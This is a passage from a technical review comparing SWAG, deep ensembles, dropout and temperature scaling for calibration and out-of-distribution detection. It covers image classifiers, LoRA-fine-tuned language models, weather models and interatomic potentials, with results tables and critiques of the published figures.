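Whether scaling comes before or after averaging matters less than what the temperature is fitted to. Rahaman and Thiery also tried scaling all the members by one shared temperature before averaging, choosing the temperature that gave the *ensemble* the best score. This did about as well as scaling afterwards. It left the members slightly overconfident, and averaging then lowered the confidence to roughly the right level. Wu and Gales likewise found little difference on CIFAR-100 when they chose the temperatures to minimize calibration error. For a wide residual network, the ensemble's ECE was 0.032 without scaling, 0.019 with scaling before averaging and 0.018 with scaling after. Using six temperatures, one for each range of ensemble confidence, reduced it to 0.012.

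### The order reverses under shift

None of these results came from naturally shifted data. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested calibration under natural shift on eight tasks and found the opposite ranking. The tasks included iWildCam and Camelyon17, mammograms from new scanners, chest X-rays and retinal photographs from other hospitals, and drawings given to networks trained on photographs. They considered Bayesian methods out of scope, so none of the 420 models they trained used SWAG.

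Each ensemble combined three trained classifiers drawn at random from a pool of several architectures, so these ensembles are more varied than a standard deep ensemble. They were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever calibration method was used. Scaling the members before averaging consistently gave lower calibration error on shifted data than scaling the average. On ordinary test data, scaling the average was better for five of the eight tasks.

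The two rankings are compatible. Scaling members separately makes an ensemble underconfident on familiar data, and shift pushes confidence up relative to accuracy. The two errors then partly cancel, much as they did for SWAG on corrupted CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 figures above can illustrate this. The ensemble of scaled networks was about 13 points underconfident. The unscaled one was probably underconfident by about 6, because its members' average confidence of around 80.6% leaves little room for overconfidence. Suppose, for simplicity, that scaling after averaging removes the error completely, and that a shift lowers accuracy by more than confidence, by the same amount for all three:

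| Ensemble | Accuracy minus confidence, familiar data | After a mild shift (2 points) | After a strong shift (10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members scaled first | +13 | +11 | +3 |
| No scaling | +6 | +4 | −4 |
| Scaled after averaging | 0 | −2 | −10 |

Scaling after averaging works best on familiar data and mild shifts, while scaling the members first works best on strong shifts. This would also explain a result that seems to contradict Roschewitz's. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup and tested them on noisy images. The unscaled ensemble had an ECE of 0.151, worse than its members' 0.066, and scaling after averaging reduced it to 0.017. But the noise lowered the ensemble's accuracy by only about six points, from 71% to 65%, which was too little to cancel its underconfidence of about 14 points on clean images. They didn't report scaling before averaging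 on the noisy images, so the experiment doesn't directly test which order is better.

The same reasoning fits another of Roschewitz and colleagues' findings. For single networks, the best way to improve calibration under shift was to enlarge the validation set by about a tenth with unrelated pictures of textures, labelled as equally likely to belong to every class. This tends to raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on everything. Adding the pictures often made calibration worse on familiar data and, for ensembles, on shifted data as well, presumably because averaging had already lowered confidence enough.

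Calibrating members first may have a second advantage when the members are very different. If one network is much more overconfident than the rest, it dominates the average even if it is no more accurate. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combined a standard network with one designed to be robust to shift, after calibrating both on familiar data. Across eleven naturally shifted datasets, the combination was highly accurate on both familiar and shifted data. Their main result is about accuracy, so it supports calibrating first but doesn't show that the combined probabilities are well calibrated. The result applies more to Roschewitz's mixed ensembles than to five copies of one architecture, which usually have similar confidence.

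Starting from a large pretrained model helped more consistently than any choice of calibration method. In Roschewitz's tests, fine-tuned versions of models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were much better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. A network of the same size trained from scratch didn't show this benefit, so it came from the pretraining. The best results came from averaging three of these fine-tuned models, each with its own temperature. Ensembles of fine-tuned DistilBERT models gained almost nothing, possibly because every member started from the same pretrained model, while Roschewitz drew ensemble members from four or five different ones.

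## Fine-tuned language models and scientific models

Fine-tuning a large pretrained model changes how much compute and memory each method needs. Pretraining a model with billions of weights five times is impractical, so ensemble members share one pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning. Fine-tuning runs are short, so SWAG saves less compute by needing only one. Memory is a bigger problem. At two bytes per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. Five fully fine-tuned copies would need 70 gigabytes, and the 22 copies that SWAG stores would need about 300. Most users therefore train only the last layer or a small set of added weights.

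The ranking of methods from image classification only partly holds for these models. For a model of atomic energies, an ensemble whose members were trained separately from scratch clearly beat SWAG on unfamiliar material. For a fine-tuned language model, an ordinary ensemble was hardly better than a single network, and an ensemble of SWAG models did best. A single SWAG run was less reliable than on images, and under dataset shift its probabilities were worse than those from ordinary fine-tuning.

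### What SWAG averages in a LoRA model

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 8. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while A and B at rank 8 have 65,536 in total, 256 times fewer.

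SWAG then averages only the entries of A and B over the checkpoints and fits its Gaussian to them. The frozen weights are the same in every sampled network, which makes it practical to store 22 copies of A and B, but also makes it practical to store an ensemble. Predictions don't take less computation, because each sampled network still needs a full pass through the model.

Averaging A and B separately can give a different result from averaging the corrections BA. For example, if A and B are single numbers, with B = 1 and A = 3 at one checkpoint and B = 3 and A = 1 at the next, the correction is 3 at both checkpoints, so its average is 3. Averaging A and B separately gives 2 for each, and so a correction of 4. The difference is small when the checkpoints are close together.

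### Commonsense and science questions

Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, applied SWAG to LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned the model with rank-8 LoRA on four multiple-choice datasets. OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets contain school science questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. For SWAG they used a constant learning rate, half the maximum used in ordinary fine-tuning. SWAG, MultiSWAG and dropout averaged 15 samples, and each ensemble combined five fine-tuning runs.

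They also compared their results with published figures for Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights. Those figures come from another group's training runs, so small differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

| Dataset | Score | LoRA alone | Dropout | Ensemble | SWA | SWAG | MultiSWA | MultiSWAG | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
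| OpenBookQA | Accuracy | 77.9% | 77.7% | 78.0% | 81.2% | 81.9% | 83.3% | 82.8% | 78.9% |
| | NLL | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| | ECE | 0.091 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.149 | 0.048 | 0.080 | 0.047 | 0.064 |
| CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | 76.2% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 78.8% | 79.2% | not given |
| | NLL | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.59 | not given |
| | ECE | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.045 | 0.142 | 0.110 | 0.077 | 0.047 | not given |
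| ARC-Easy | Accuracy | 78.3% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 82.7% | 80.9% | 83.7% | 83.7% | 85.1% |
| | NLL | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| | ECE | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.066 | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| ARC-Challenge | Accuracy | 57.8% | 55.4% | 57.6% | 63.5% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 66.5% | 65.3% |
| | NLL | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.87 | 1.12 | 1.19 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| | ECE | 0.303 | 0.078 | 0.053 | 0.279 | 0.109 | 0.149 | 0.049 | 0.074 |

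Two of these numbers look wrong. MultiSWA's NLL on OpenBookQA is identical to SWA's, although its Brier score is much better and ensembling cut SWA's NLL by 29% to 36% on the other datasets. The ECE of 0.303 for LoRA alone on ARC-Challenge has a standard error of 0.194, but the NLL hardly varied between the three runs, so one run's ECE is probably faulty.

In the 2019 image experiments, averaging the weights (SWA) lowered NLL on every network. Here, SWA raised accuracy by one to six points but also raised NLL by 29% to 64%. Sampling then reversed most of the increase in NLL. SWAG had a lower NLL than LoRA alone on three datasets, though only barely on ARC-Challenge, and a higher one on CommonsenseQA.

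The timing of the checkpoints may explain SWA's overconfidence. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that language models are better calibrated early in fine-tuning than later. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on SciQ, another set of science questions, accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4% between the early and late steps, but ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.063. SWAG collects its checkpoints late in training, so the collection phase may cause part of the overconfidence that SWAG's sampling removes.

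Temperature scaling might also have removed much of SWA's calibration error. It usually helps most when a model is accurate but badly calibrated, as SWA was, and on CIFAR-100 it achieved most of the improvement that sampling did. Onal and colleagues didn't test it, so their results don't show whether SWAG's 15 passes per question were worth the computation.

Dropout made almost no difference on three of the four datasets, probably because it affected only the small added matrices. The ordinary ensemble also gained little, which Onal and colleagues call surprising. The DistilBERT ensembles in the WILDS tests, whose members also shared a pretrained model, gained similarly little. LoRA normally starts with B at zero, so every member of a LoRA ensemble begins as the same network.

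Sharing a pretrained model can't be the whole explanation, because the five SWA runs also shared one and still benefited greatly from averaging. The ordinary runs may have stopped too early to become different from one another, which would also explain their lower accuracy. Ensembles don't always do poorly on text, since one beat SWAG on SST-2 in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*.

MultiSWAG had the best NLL on all four datasets among the methods that Onal and colleagues ran themselves. Compared with a single SWAG run, it lowered NLL by 15% to 25% and raised accuracy by one to four points, but it needed five fine-tuning runs instead of one. The total number of samples seems to have stayed at 15, in which case predictions took no more computation than with SWAG.

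MultiSWAG and MultiSWA were about equally accurate, but MultiSWAG had a lower NLL. Onal and colleagues conclude that the gain in accuracy comes from averaging weights and combining several runs, and that the gain in calibration comes from sampling. Without a comparison to temperature-scaled MultiSWA, only the conclusion about accuracy is secure.

### Questions from a different dataset

Onal and colleagues also took the models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested them on questions from the ARC sets and from the law and computer science parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects.

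| Test set | Score | LoRA alone | Ensemble | SWAG | MultiSWAG | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Accuracy | 60.2% | 60.6% | 64.6% | 67.4% | 78.5% |
| | NLL | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| | ECE | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.074 | 0.038 | 0.062 |
| ARC-Challenge | Accuracy | 50.7% | 50.4% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 69.2% |
| | NLL | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| | ECE | 0.109 | 0.115 | 0.155 | 0.082 | 0.088 |
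| MMLU law | Accuracy | 34.4% | 34.0% | 40.1% | 42.5% | 37.3% |
| | NLL | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| | ECE | 0.152 | 0.158 | 0.201 | 0.139 | 0.247 |
| MMLU computer science | Accuracy | 42.8% | 43.4% | 44.1% | 46.1% | 45.1% |
| | NLL | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.60 | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| | ECE | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.207 | 0.154 | 0.158 |

One SWAG run was more accurate than LoRA alone on all four test sets, but its NLL and ECE were worse on all four. On corrupted images, by contrast, SWAG's advantage in NLL generally grew with the shift. Sampling still helped on the four test sets, since SWA, which doesn't sample, had far higher NLLs, between 1.43 and 2.56, but it didn't lower confidence enough. Onal and colleagues note that a scale setting controls how far the samples fall from the mean, but they left it at 1.

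On the law questions, every method in the table had a worse NLL than 1.39, the score for giving each of four answers a probability of 25%. The paper's abstract describes its approach as more robust to distribution shift. That is fair for accuracy, but for probabilities it is true mainly of MultiSWAG on the ARC questions.

Xie and colleagues ran a similar test in October 2026 with a newer model, Llama3-8B, but did not include SWAG, deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout or temperature scaling. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on ARC-Easy. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an ECE of 0.065 on ARC-Easy, 0.067 on SciQ, 0.183 on ARC-Challenge and 0.254 on CommonsenseQA.

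Most of the rise in ECE on ARC-Challenge seems to come from harder questions rather than the change of dataset. The same model fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge itself still had an ECE of 0.172 there. Fine-tuning on SciQ gave an ECE of 0.064 on SciQ, almost the same as fine-tuning on ARC-Easy did. Moving a model from one question set to another can therefore be a weaker test of shift than it appears.

Xie and colleagues keep a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning, or the pretrained model itself. During training, they penalize predictions that move too far from that copy's and add a second penalty based on its internal features. This lowered ECE to 0.093 on ARC-Challenge, 0.025 on SciQ and 0.125 on CommonsenseQA, with one pass per question, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by about two points. Future tests of SWAG on language models should include this method, or at least an early checkpoint,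 as a baseline.

### Prediction intervals and their coverage

Many scientific models predict numbers, as on PovertyMap, so their calibration concerns prediction intervals. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside a model's intervals. A model whose 90% intervals have coverage well below 90% is overconfident. Interval width also matters, because a model can reach any coverage if its intervals are wide enough.

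With 19 sampled predictions, the range from the smallest to the largest is a 90% interval. If the true value behaves like one more sample, it is equally likely to take any of 20 ranks, and only two of those lie outside the range. A score called W1 averages, over all 20 ranks, the gap between the observed and expected share of true values below each rank, so a perfectly calibrated model scores zero. If all 19 predictions are identical and the true value is above or below them equally often, W1 is 0.225.

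*MUBen* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2023) uses a related score, the average squared gap between expected and observed shares. This benchmark of molecular property prediction includes all four methods, with temperature scaling for the classification tasks. It fine-tunes pretrained models that represent molecules as text, as graphs of atoms and bonds, or as three-dimensional structures. It splits each dataset by scaffold, the core structure of a molecule, so the test molecules have different cores from the training molecules. This shift is realistic because chemists often want predictions for new kinds of molecule.

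### Weather forecasts

*Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* compares SWAG and MultiSWAG on ClimaX, a pretrained weather model with 108 million weights. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA to predict a standard measure of upper-air pressure three days ahead. They repeated the experiment 20 times, or eight times for MultiSWAG, with each MultiSWAG repeat combining ten runs. They did not test a separate deep ensemble.

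For numerical predictions, temperature scaling multiplies each sample's distance from the mean by a number T, which the researchers fitted on held-out data. For dropout on ClimaX, they used contextual dropout, which learns a different dropout rate for each input.

| Method | W1 before scaling | W1 after scaling | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.225 | 0.068 | 28.6 hours |
| MultiSWAG | 0.224 | 0.068 | 11.9 days |
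| Contextual dropout | 0.115 | 0.069 | 34.7 hours |
| Stochastic attention | 0.047 | not scaled | 3 minutes |

Before temperature scaling, SWAG scored the same as 19 identical forecasts. In one run, its ranges for summer forecasts averaged 35 units wide, and scaling widened them to about 1,020. SWAG could still show which forecasts were more uncertain, but nearly all of the width came from scaling. Nine more training runs improved W1 by only 0.001 and hardly changed accuracy, unlike in the language-model experiment.

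The ranges are narrow only partly because of SWAG. Its samples differ only because their weights differ, but some of the error in a three-day forecast comes from details that the model can't predict with any weights. Even a perfect Bayesian average would be overconfident if it left out this error.

Stochastic attention, the method the paper proposes, randomizes how the model weighs different parts of its input. The researchers fitted its one setting to errors on held-out data, so comparing it with unscaled SWAG is unfair, and the results after scaling are the better comparison. Stochastic attention still had a lower W1 than SWAG after scaling, with narrower ranges.

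Temperature scaling also performed well under a change of season. The researchers left summer or winter out of the data used to fit T and then tested on that season. The fitted values of T changed by at most 1.4%, and W1 hardly at all. This was a mild shift, though, because the fine-tuning data still covered every season.

### Extrapolation on small datasets

The same researchers tested ordinary Monte Carlo dropout on eight small regression datasets, using transformers they trained from scratch. Before scaling, dropout had the lowest W1 on four datasets, MultiSWAG on the other four, and SWAG on none. Some leads were negligible, such as MultiSWAG's 0.023 against dropout's 0.024 on ship-propulsion data. Coverage was sometimes very poor. On a wine-quality dataset, the 90% intervals contained 24% of the true values with dropout, 26% with SWAG and 34% with MultiSWAG.

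They then tested how well the networks extrapolated by holding out the rows with the highest values of one feature, about a tenth of the data. They fitted the temperatures on the remaining data.

| Dataset | SWAG coverage | Dropout coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants | 90% | 91% |
| Wine quality | 92% | 90% |
| Concrete strength | 79% | 83% |
| Ship propulsion | 69% | 33% |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 12% | 20% |

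A temperature fitted on familiar data worked well enough for the power plant and wine datasets but failed badly for the buildings dataset. The score on familiar data did little to predict this failure, since both methods had been much better calibrated on the buildings data than on the wine data before scaling.

MultiSWAG needed ten training runs per test, so the researchers tried it on only 24 of the 183 combinations of feature and data split. On those it had the lowest average W1. Most of that advantage came from the ship data, where it was the only method with coverage near 90%. These networks did not start from a shared pretrained model, so ten separate runs could differ much more than ten fine-tunings of ClimaX.

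### Atoms in an unfamiliar phase

Willow, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing*, compared SWAG with an ensemble of ten networks. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, which lets chemists simulate a material without repeating slow quantum calculations. The training data contained 48,000 arrangements of liquid boron nitride. The test data contained 6,000 more liquid arrangements and 5,000 solid ones, a phase absent from the training data. Each network also predicted the variance of its errors, so the uncertainty intervals didn't depend only on disagreement between networks.

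| Method | Energy error, liquid | Energy error, solid |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.20 | 7.39 |
| SWAG | 0.23 | 8.18 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.14 | 6.94 |

SWAG was less accurate than a single network on both phases. On the liquid, its force intervals were much better calibrated than the ensemble's, with a calibration error of 0.00003 versus 0.0085. Willow and colleagues therefore recommend SWAG when calibration matters more than accuracy.

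That advice is only safe for the liquid. On the solid, SWAG's energy errors were about 36 times as large, but its predicted uncertainty was far too small for those errors. The single network was also severely overconfident. The ensemble's predicted uncertainty followed its actual errors much more closely, although its energy predictions were still not well calibrated.

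## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Willow's group tested networks on solid boron nitride, which was not in their training data, and could still compare the predictions with the true energy. When an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier was trained on, there is no correct class for it to predict. Researchers therefore mix such inputs with ordinary ones, rank them all by an uncertainty score and measure how well the ranking separates the two types.

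In the most direct recent comparison, SWAG separated unfamiliar inputs from ones like the training data almost as well as an ensemble of five networks. In other tests it did much worse, sometimes no better than guessing, and its performance seems to depend heavily on its settings.

### Entropy and disagreement

The usual score is the entropy $H(\bar p)$ of the averaged prediction $\bar p$. It can be high because every network is unsure, or because the networks are sure of different things. Mutual information measures only the disagreement, by subtracting the average entropy of the S separate predictions:

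$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s)$$

Inputs A and B below are the ones used earlier to show how disagreement between the networks affects their average. Input C is new, and all three networks give it a probability of one half.

| Input | Probabilities from the three networks | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
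| B | 0.99, 0.88, 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Input C could be a blurry photograph that might show either of two known animals. It has the highest entropy of the three inputs, but B has the highest mutual information. In theory, mutual information is therefore the better score for finding unknown classes, since ordinary test sets also contain ambiguous images. A single network always has a mutual information of zero, with or without temperature scaling, so its users have to rank inputs by entropy or confidence.

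### A small AUROC

AUROC measures how often an unknown input scores higher than a known one. Suppose three known inputs have entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two unknown inputs have 0.4 and 0.6. The unknown input has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of one known and one unknown input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means the method is usually more certain about the unknown inputs.

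AUROC doesn't depend on how common unknown inputs are, so it can make a detector look more useful than it is when they are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are unknown, and a cutoff catches six of them while also flagging 5% of the known ones. Someone has to look through about 500 known inputs to find those six.

### Good calibration is not enough

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy on known classes, and detection compares the scores of known and unknown inputs. A network can do well on either one and fail the other. Two invented networks, both 90% accurate on known classes, show this:

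| | Confidence on known inputs | Confidence on unknown inputs | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | always 0.90 | always 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second network | always 0.99 | always 0.98 | 0.09 | 1.0 |

The first is perfectly calibrated and useless for detection. The second is overconfident by nine points, yet it separates the two groups perfectly.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so temperature scaling can't change it in a two-class problem. With more classes, the order can change. For example, a ten-class network might give one input a logit of 5, a logit of 4 and eight of −10, and a second input one logit of 5 and nine of 1. At a temperature of 1, the network is less confident about the first input (0.73 against 0.86). At a temperature of 2, it is less confident about the second (0.45 against 0.62), because a higher temperature gives more weight to the many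 weak alternatives. This may help or hurt detection, and a temperature fitted only on known classes isn't chosen to improve it.

### Half of CIFAR-10

Maddox and colleagues trained a WideResNet on the first five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested it on all ten. This is a fairly hard test, because several of the new classes resemble old ones. Trucks look like cars, and dogs look like cats. For each method, they made one histogram of entropies for the known classes and another for the unknown classes, and measured how different the two histograms were:

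| Method | Separation of the entropy histograms |
|---|---|
| SWAG | 3.31 |
| Single network | 3.14 |
| Dropout | 3.04 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 2.98 |
| Diagonal SWAG | 2.27 |
| SWA | 1.68 |

The paper states that SWAG and dropout did best, but the single network scored higher than dropout. The appendix also describes the histograms as more distinct for both versions of SWAG than for the other methods, although diagonal SWAG came second to last.

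Weight averaging worsened the score, from 3.14 with ordinary training to 1.68 with SWA. Sampling around the averaged weights, as SWAG does, almost doubled SWA's score, but most of that gain only reversed the earlier drop. SWAG scored only 0.17 higher than ordinary training.

That gain is too small to mean much with this score. The table calls it a "JS-Distance", but the calculation is a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up a term for each bin of the histograms:

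$$\sum_b (P_b - Q_b)\,\log\frac{P_b}{Q_b}$$

Here $P_b$ and $Q_b$ are the shares of known and unknown images in bin b. Nearly empty bins can have a large effect on the score. A bin with 1% of the unknown images and 0.1% of the known ones (five images) adds 0.02. If those five images moved to another bin, the logarithm would be infinite without smoothing, so Maddox and colleagues smoothed the bins with a constant of 10⁻⁷. Assuming they added it to each share, the bin would then add 0.12. Two such changes would be enough to account for SWAG's lead over the single network.

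The score also doesn't reflect direction, so it would be just as high if the network were more certain about the unknown classes. AUROC avoids both problems. The published scores are also reported without any measure of spread, so the experiment is only weak evidence that SWAG is good at detection. It doesn't show how SWAG compares with deep ensembles, because it didn't include one.

### House numbers, newsgroups and bacteria

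The 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues included ensembles but not SWAG. They gave their CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Temperature scaling produced the highest entropy on these images, which is surprising because it had performed poorly under strong corruption.

However, detection requires entropy to be higher on unknown images than on familiar ones. A temperature above 1 raises entropy on every image, and raising it equally on both kinds would not improve detection. Ovadia and colleagues published histograms of entropy and confidence for this test, not AUROC, so the result doesn't establish that temperature scaling was the best detector. They single out the ensembles for combining high accuracy with high entropy on the house numbers, which is more useful than high entropy alone.

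A simpler network trained on handwritten digits did much worse. Most methods gave predictions with very low entropy and high confidence on letters from the Not-MNIST dataset. The exception was variational inference, which had also done best on strongly rotated digits.

The text network learned ten of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, then was tested on the other ten and on unrelated sentences. Ensembles gave the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy on a mix of known and unknown text. Temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty on the ten new topics, although it had produced high entropy on house numbers. Ensembles also did best on DNA sequences, where the network had learned ten classes of bacteria and the test included sixty others. Dropout came second, ahead of temperature scaling.

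### A benchmark with many tasks

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested SWAG, dropout, deep ensembles and temperature scaling alongside 15 other methods. They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for 50 more epochs on ImageNet and repeated each method's best settings with five random seeds. SWAG averaged 30 samples and the ensemble had five members. They also ran the methods on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet.

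The "OOD" images in these experiments are ordinary ImageNet test images with corruptions of strength 2, not images from unknown classes, and the task is to tell them from clean ones. A method can detect blur well and still assign high confidence to its prediction for an unknown animal, so these results are only indirect evidence about unknown classes.

The best detector at that strength was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far the network's internal features lie from those of each known class. It had an unfair advantage because it was the only method trained to recognise corrupted images, and those images were corrupted at exactly the strength used in the test. From strength 3 upward, it did worse than both the deep ensemble and a "shallow" ensemble, which is a single network with several output layers. At strengths 4 and 5, it also did worse than the ordinary network. The worst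 method at strength 2, which also uses internal features, had an AUROC of 0.675.

The ranking was different for each task:

| Task on ImageNet | Result |
|---|---|
| Telling strongly corrupted images from clean ones | Deep and shallow ensembles lead |
| Calibration on clean images | Temperature scaling and a Laplace approximation greatly improve on the ordinary network |
| Predicting which answers are wrong | Most methods are within 0.014 AUROC of the ordinary network |
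| Matching disagreement between human labellers | Nearly all rank correlations are between 0.37 and 0.46, with SWAG below the ordinary network |

No method led on every measure. Temperature scaling, for example, was among the best for calibration but no better than the ordinary network at predicting mistakes.

Rankings on CIFAR-10 also predicted ImageNet rankings poorly. The rank correlation between the two datasets was 0.37 for detection and 0.61 for ECE. SWAG was among the best methods at matching human disagreement on CIFAR-10 but was below the ordinary network on ImageNet. These differences are a good reason to be careful with the SWAG literature, because much of it relies on CIFAR.

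The benchmark also undermines the theoretical case for mutual information. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the average entropy of the separate predictions almost always detected corrupted images better than mutual information did. The two scores gave similar rankings, with rank correlations of 0.78 or more for every averaging method on ImageNet and above 0.99 for SWAG on CIFAR-10, so mutual information may add little beyond entropy for SWAG. To avoid penalising a method for a badly chosen score, the researchers tried 14 scores for each averaging method and reported the best. Temperature scaling had only one, which somewhat favours the averaging methods.

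Another result suggests that SWAG's disagreement isn't always a sensible measure of what a network doesn't know. Networks should disagree less as the training set grows. These are the average values of mutual information on CIFAR-10 test images:

| Share of the training set | Dropout | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.103 | 0.285 |
| 50% | 0.046 | 0.348 |
| 100% | 0.037 | 0.033 |

Dropout behaved as expected. SWAG's disagreement rose as the training set grew from 10% to 50% of its full size, then fell by a factor of ten with the full set. SWAG's learning rate or checkpoint timing was probably wrong for the smaller runs. With the full training set, the deep ensemble's disagreement was 0.037, so disagreement on familiar images was about the same for all three methods.

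### Does staying in one basin limit SWAG?

SWAG samples from one loss basin, while the members of an ensemble usually end up in different ones. Gillis and Trappenberg write that this limits SWAG's ability to detect out-of-distribution inputs. If they are right, methods that use several independent training runs should detect unknown classes clearly better than methods that use a single run.

The best test is in *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026), which uses CIFAR-10 as the known data and images from other classes as the unfamiliar inputs. These images are either "near", meaning similar to CIFAR-10, or "far", meaning very different from it.

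| Method | Training runs | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 1 | 0.9003 | 0.9419 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 0.9110 | 0.9463 |
| Perturb-and-Correct | 1 | 0.9155 | 0.9509 |

The ensemble beat SWAG, as the claim predicts, but only slightly. On the near images, SWAG put 9.97% of pairs in the wrong order and the ensemble 8.90%. On the far images, the figures were 5.81% and 5.37%. These gaps are small given that the ensemble needed four extra training runs, and they are much smaller than the gaps in NLL on corrupted CIFAR-10 in Daxberger's experiment.

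The third row is harder to reconcile with the claim. Perturb-and-Correct makes a random change to one layer of a trained network, then refits the next layer so that its outputs on a sample of training data stay almost the same. Repeating this gives a set of networks that agree on familiar inputs but can disagree elsewhere. The changes are large, so these networks may lie well outside the region that SWAG samples, but they all come from one training run and still beat five independently trained networks. Quint developed the method and probably tuned it more carefully than SWAG, but the result shows that good detection doesn't require several runs. The shallow ensemble in the ImageNet benchmark also needs only one run and supports the same conclusion.

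SWAG has no step that makes its sampled networks agree on familiar inputs, so widening the Gaussian improves detection only if it increases disagreement more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. The lack of such a step could limit SWAG's detection as much as sampling from a single basin of the loss does.

Sampling within each basin can also improve detection beyond what several basins achieve alone. In the experiments by Jordahn and colleagues, ensembles of 10 or 20 Bayesian networks, including SWAG models, had a higher AUROC than ordinary ensembles, despite doing worse on test data like the training data. The best Bayesian method varied with the dataset and the network. On QM9, a collection of small molecules, an ensemble of SWAG models detected unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary ensemble, but an ensemble of SWA networks did better still, so the gain there seems to come from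 averaging the weights, which had hurt detection in the 2019 experiment.

The sleep-scoring study, *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, found that methods using several basins performed best overall. Averaging networks often made it easier to detect recordings from other laboratories or species and stretches spoiled by signal artifacts, but not moments where two human scorers disagreed. The unfamiliar recordings contained the same sleep stages as the training data, so apart from the artifacts, this again tested shift rather than unknown classes.

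Two other studies from 2026 are less favourable to SWAG. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* tested whether networks trained to classify the sentiment of sentences could recognise news articles as unfamiliar. When inputs were ranked by mutual information over 200 samples, SWAG had a lower AUROC than the methods in the paper's main comparison, although its accuracy was competitive. Entropy might have been a fairer score, since mutual information did poorly in the ImageNet benchmark, but the methods that outperformed SWAG were also scored by mutual information.

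*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports the worst results. SWAG's AUROC averaged 0.53 over eight classes held out of ImageNet, hardly better than guessing, and ranged from 0.36 for pineapples to 0.72 for volcanoes. In one test on another dataset it was 0.19, so SWAG was usually more certain about the unknown inputs than about familiar ones. Sampling weights from only one basin of the loss can't easily explain a score that far below chance, since too little disagreement among the samples would push AUROC towards that of a single network.

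The experiment limited every method to the memory of three copies of the weights. SWAG normally stores 22, so the limit left almost no room for the low-rank part of its covariance. The same limit hurt deep ensembles, which did very well on small networks but progressively worse on larger ones. In the same study, SWAG beat every other method on some kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but it was extremely sensitive to its settings. Anyone using SWAG to detect unknown inputs should therefore test its learning rate and variance scale on some unfamiliar data first, and judge the result on different data.

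## Why ensembles usually do better under shift

An ensemble of about five networks gave better probabilities than one SWAG run in most shift tests that included both. The usual explanation is that separately trained networks disagree more than networks sampled around one solution, so averaging them corrects more errors and removes more overconfidence. Experiments support this fairly well, although the most detailed ones used simplified versions of SWAG. A closer approximation to Bayesian averaging is a much less plausible explanation, because a nearly exact Bayesian average handles corrupted images badly. There is also good evidence that the advantage is not unique to ensembles, since a single, much larger network can match one.

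### What averaging guarantees

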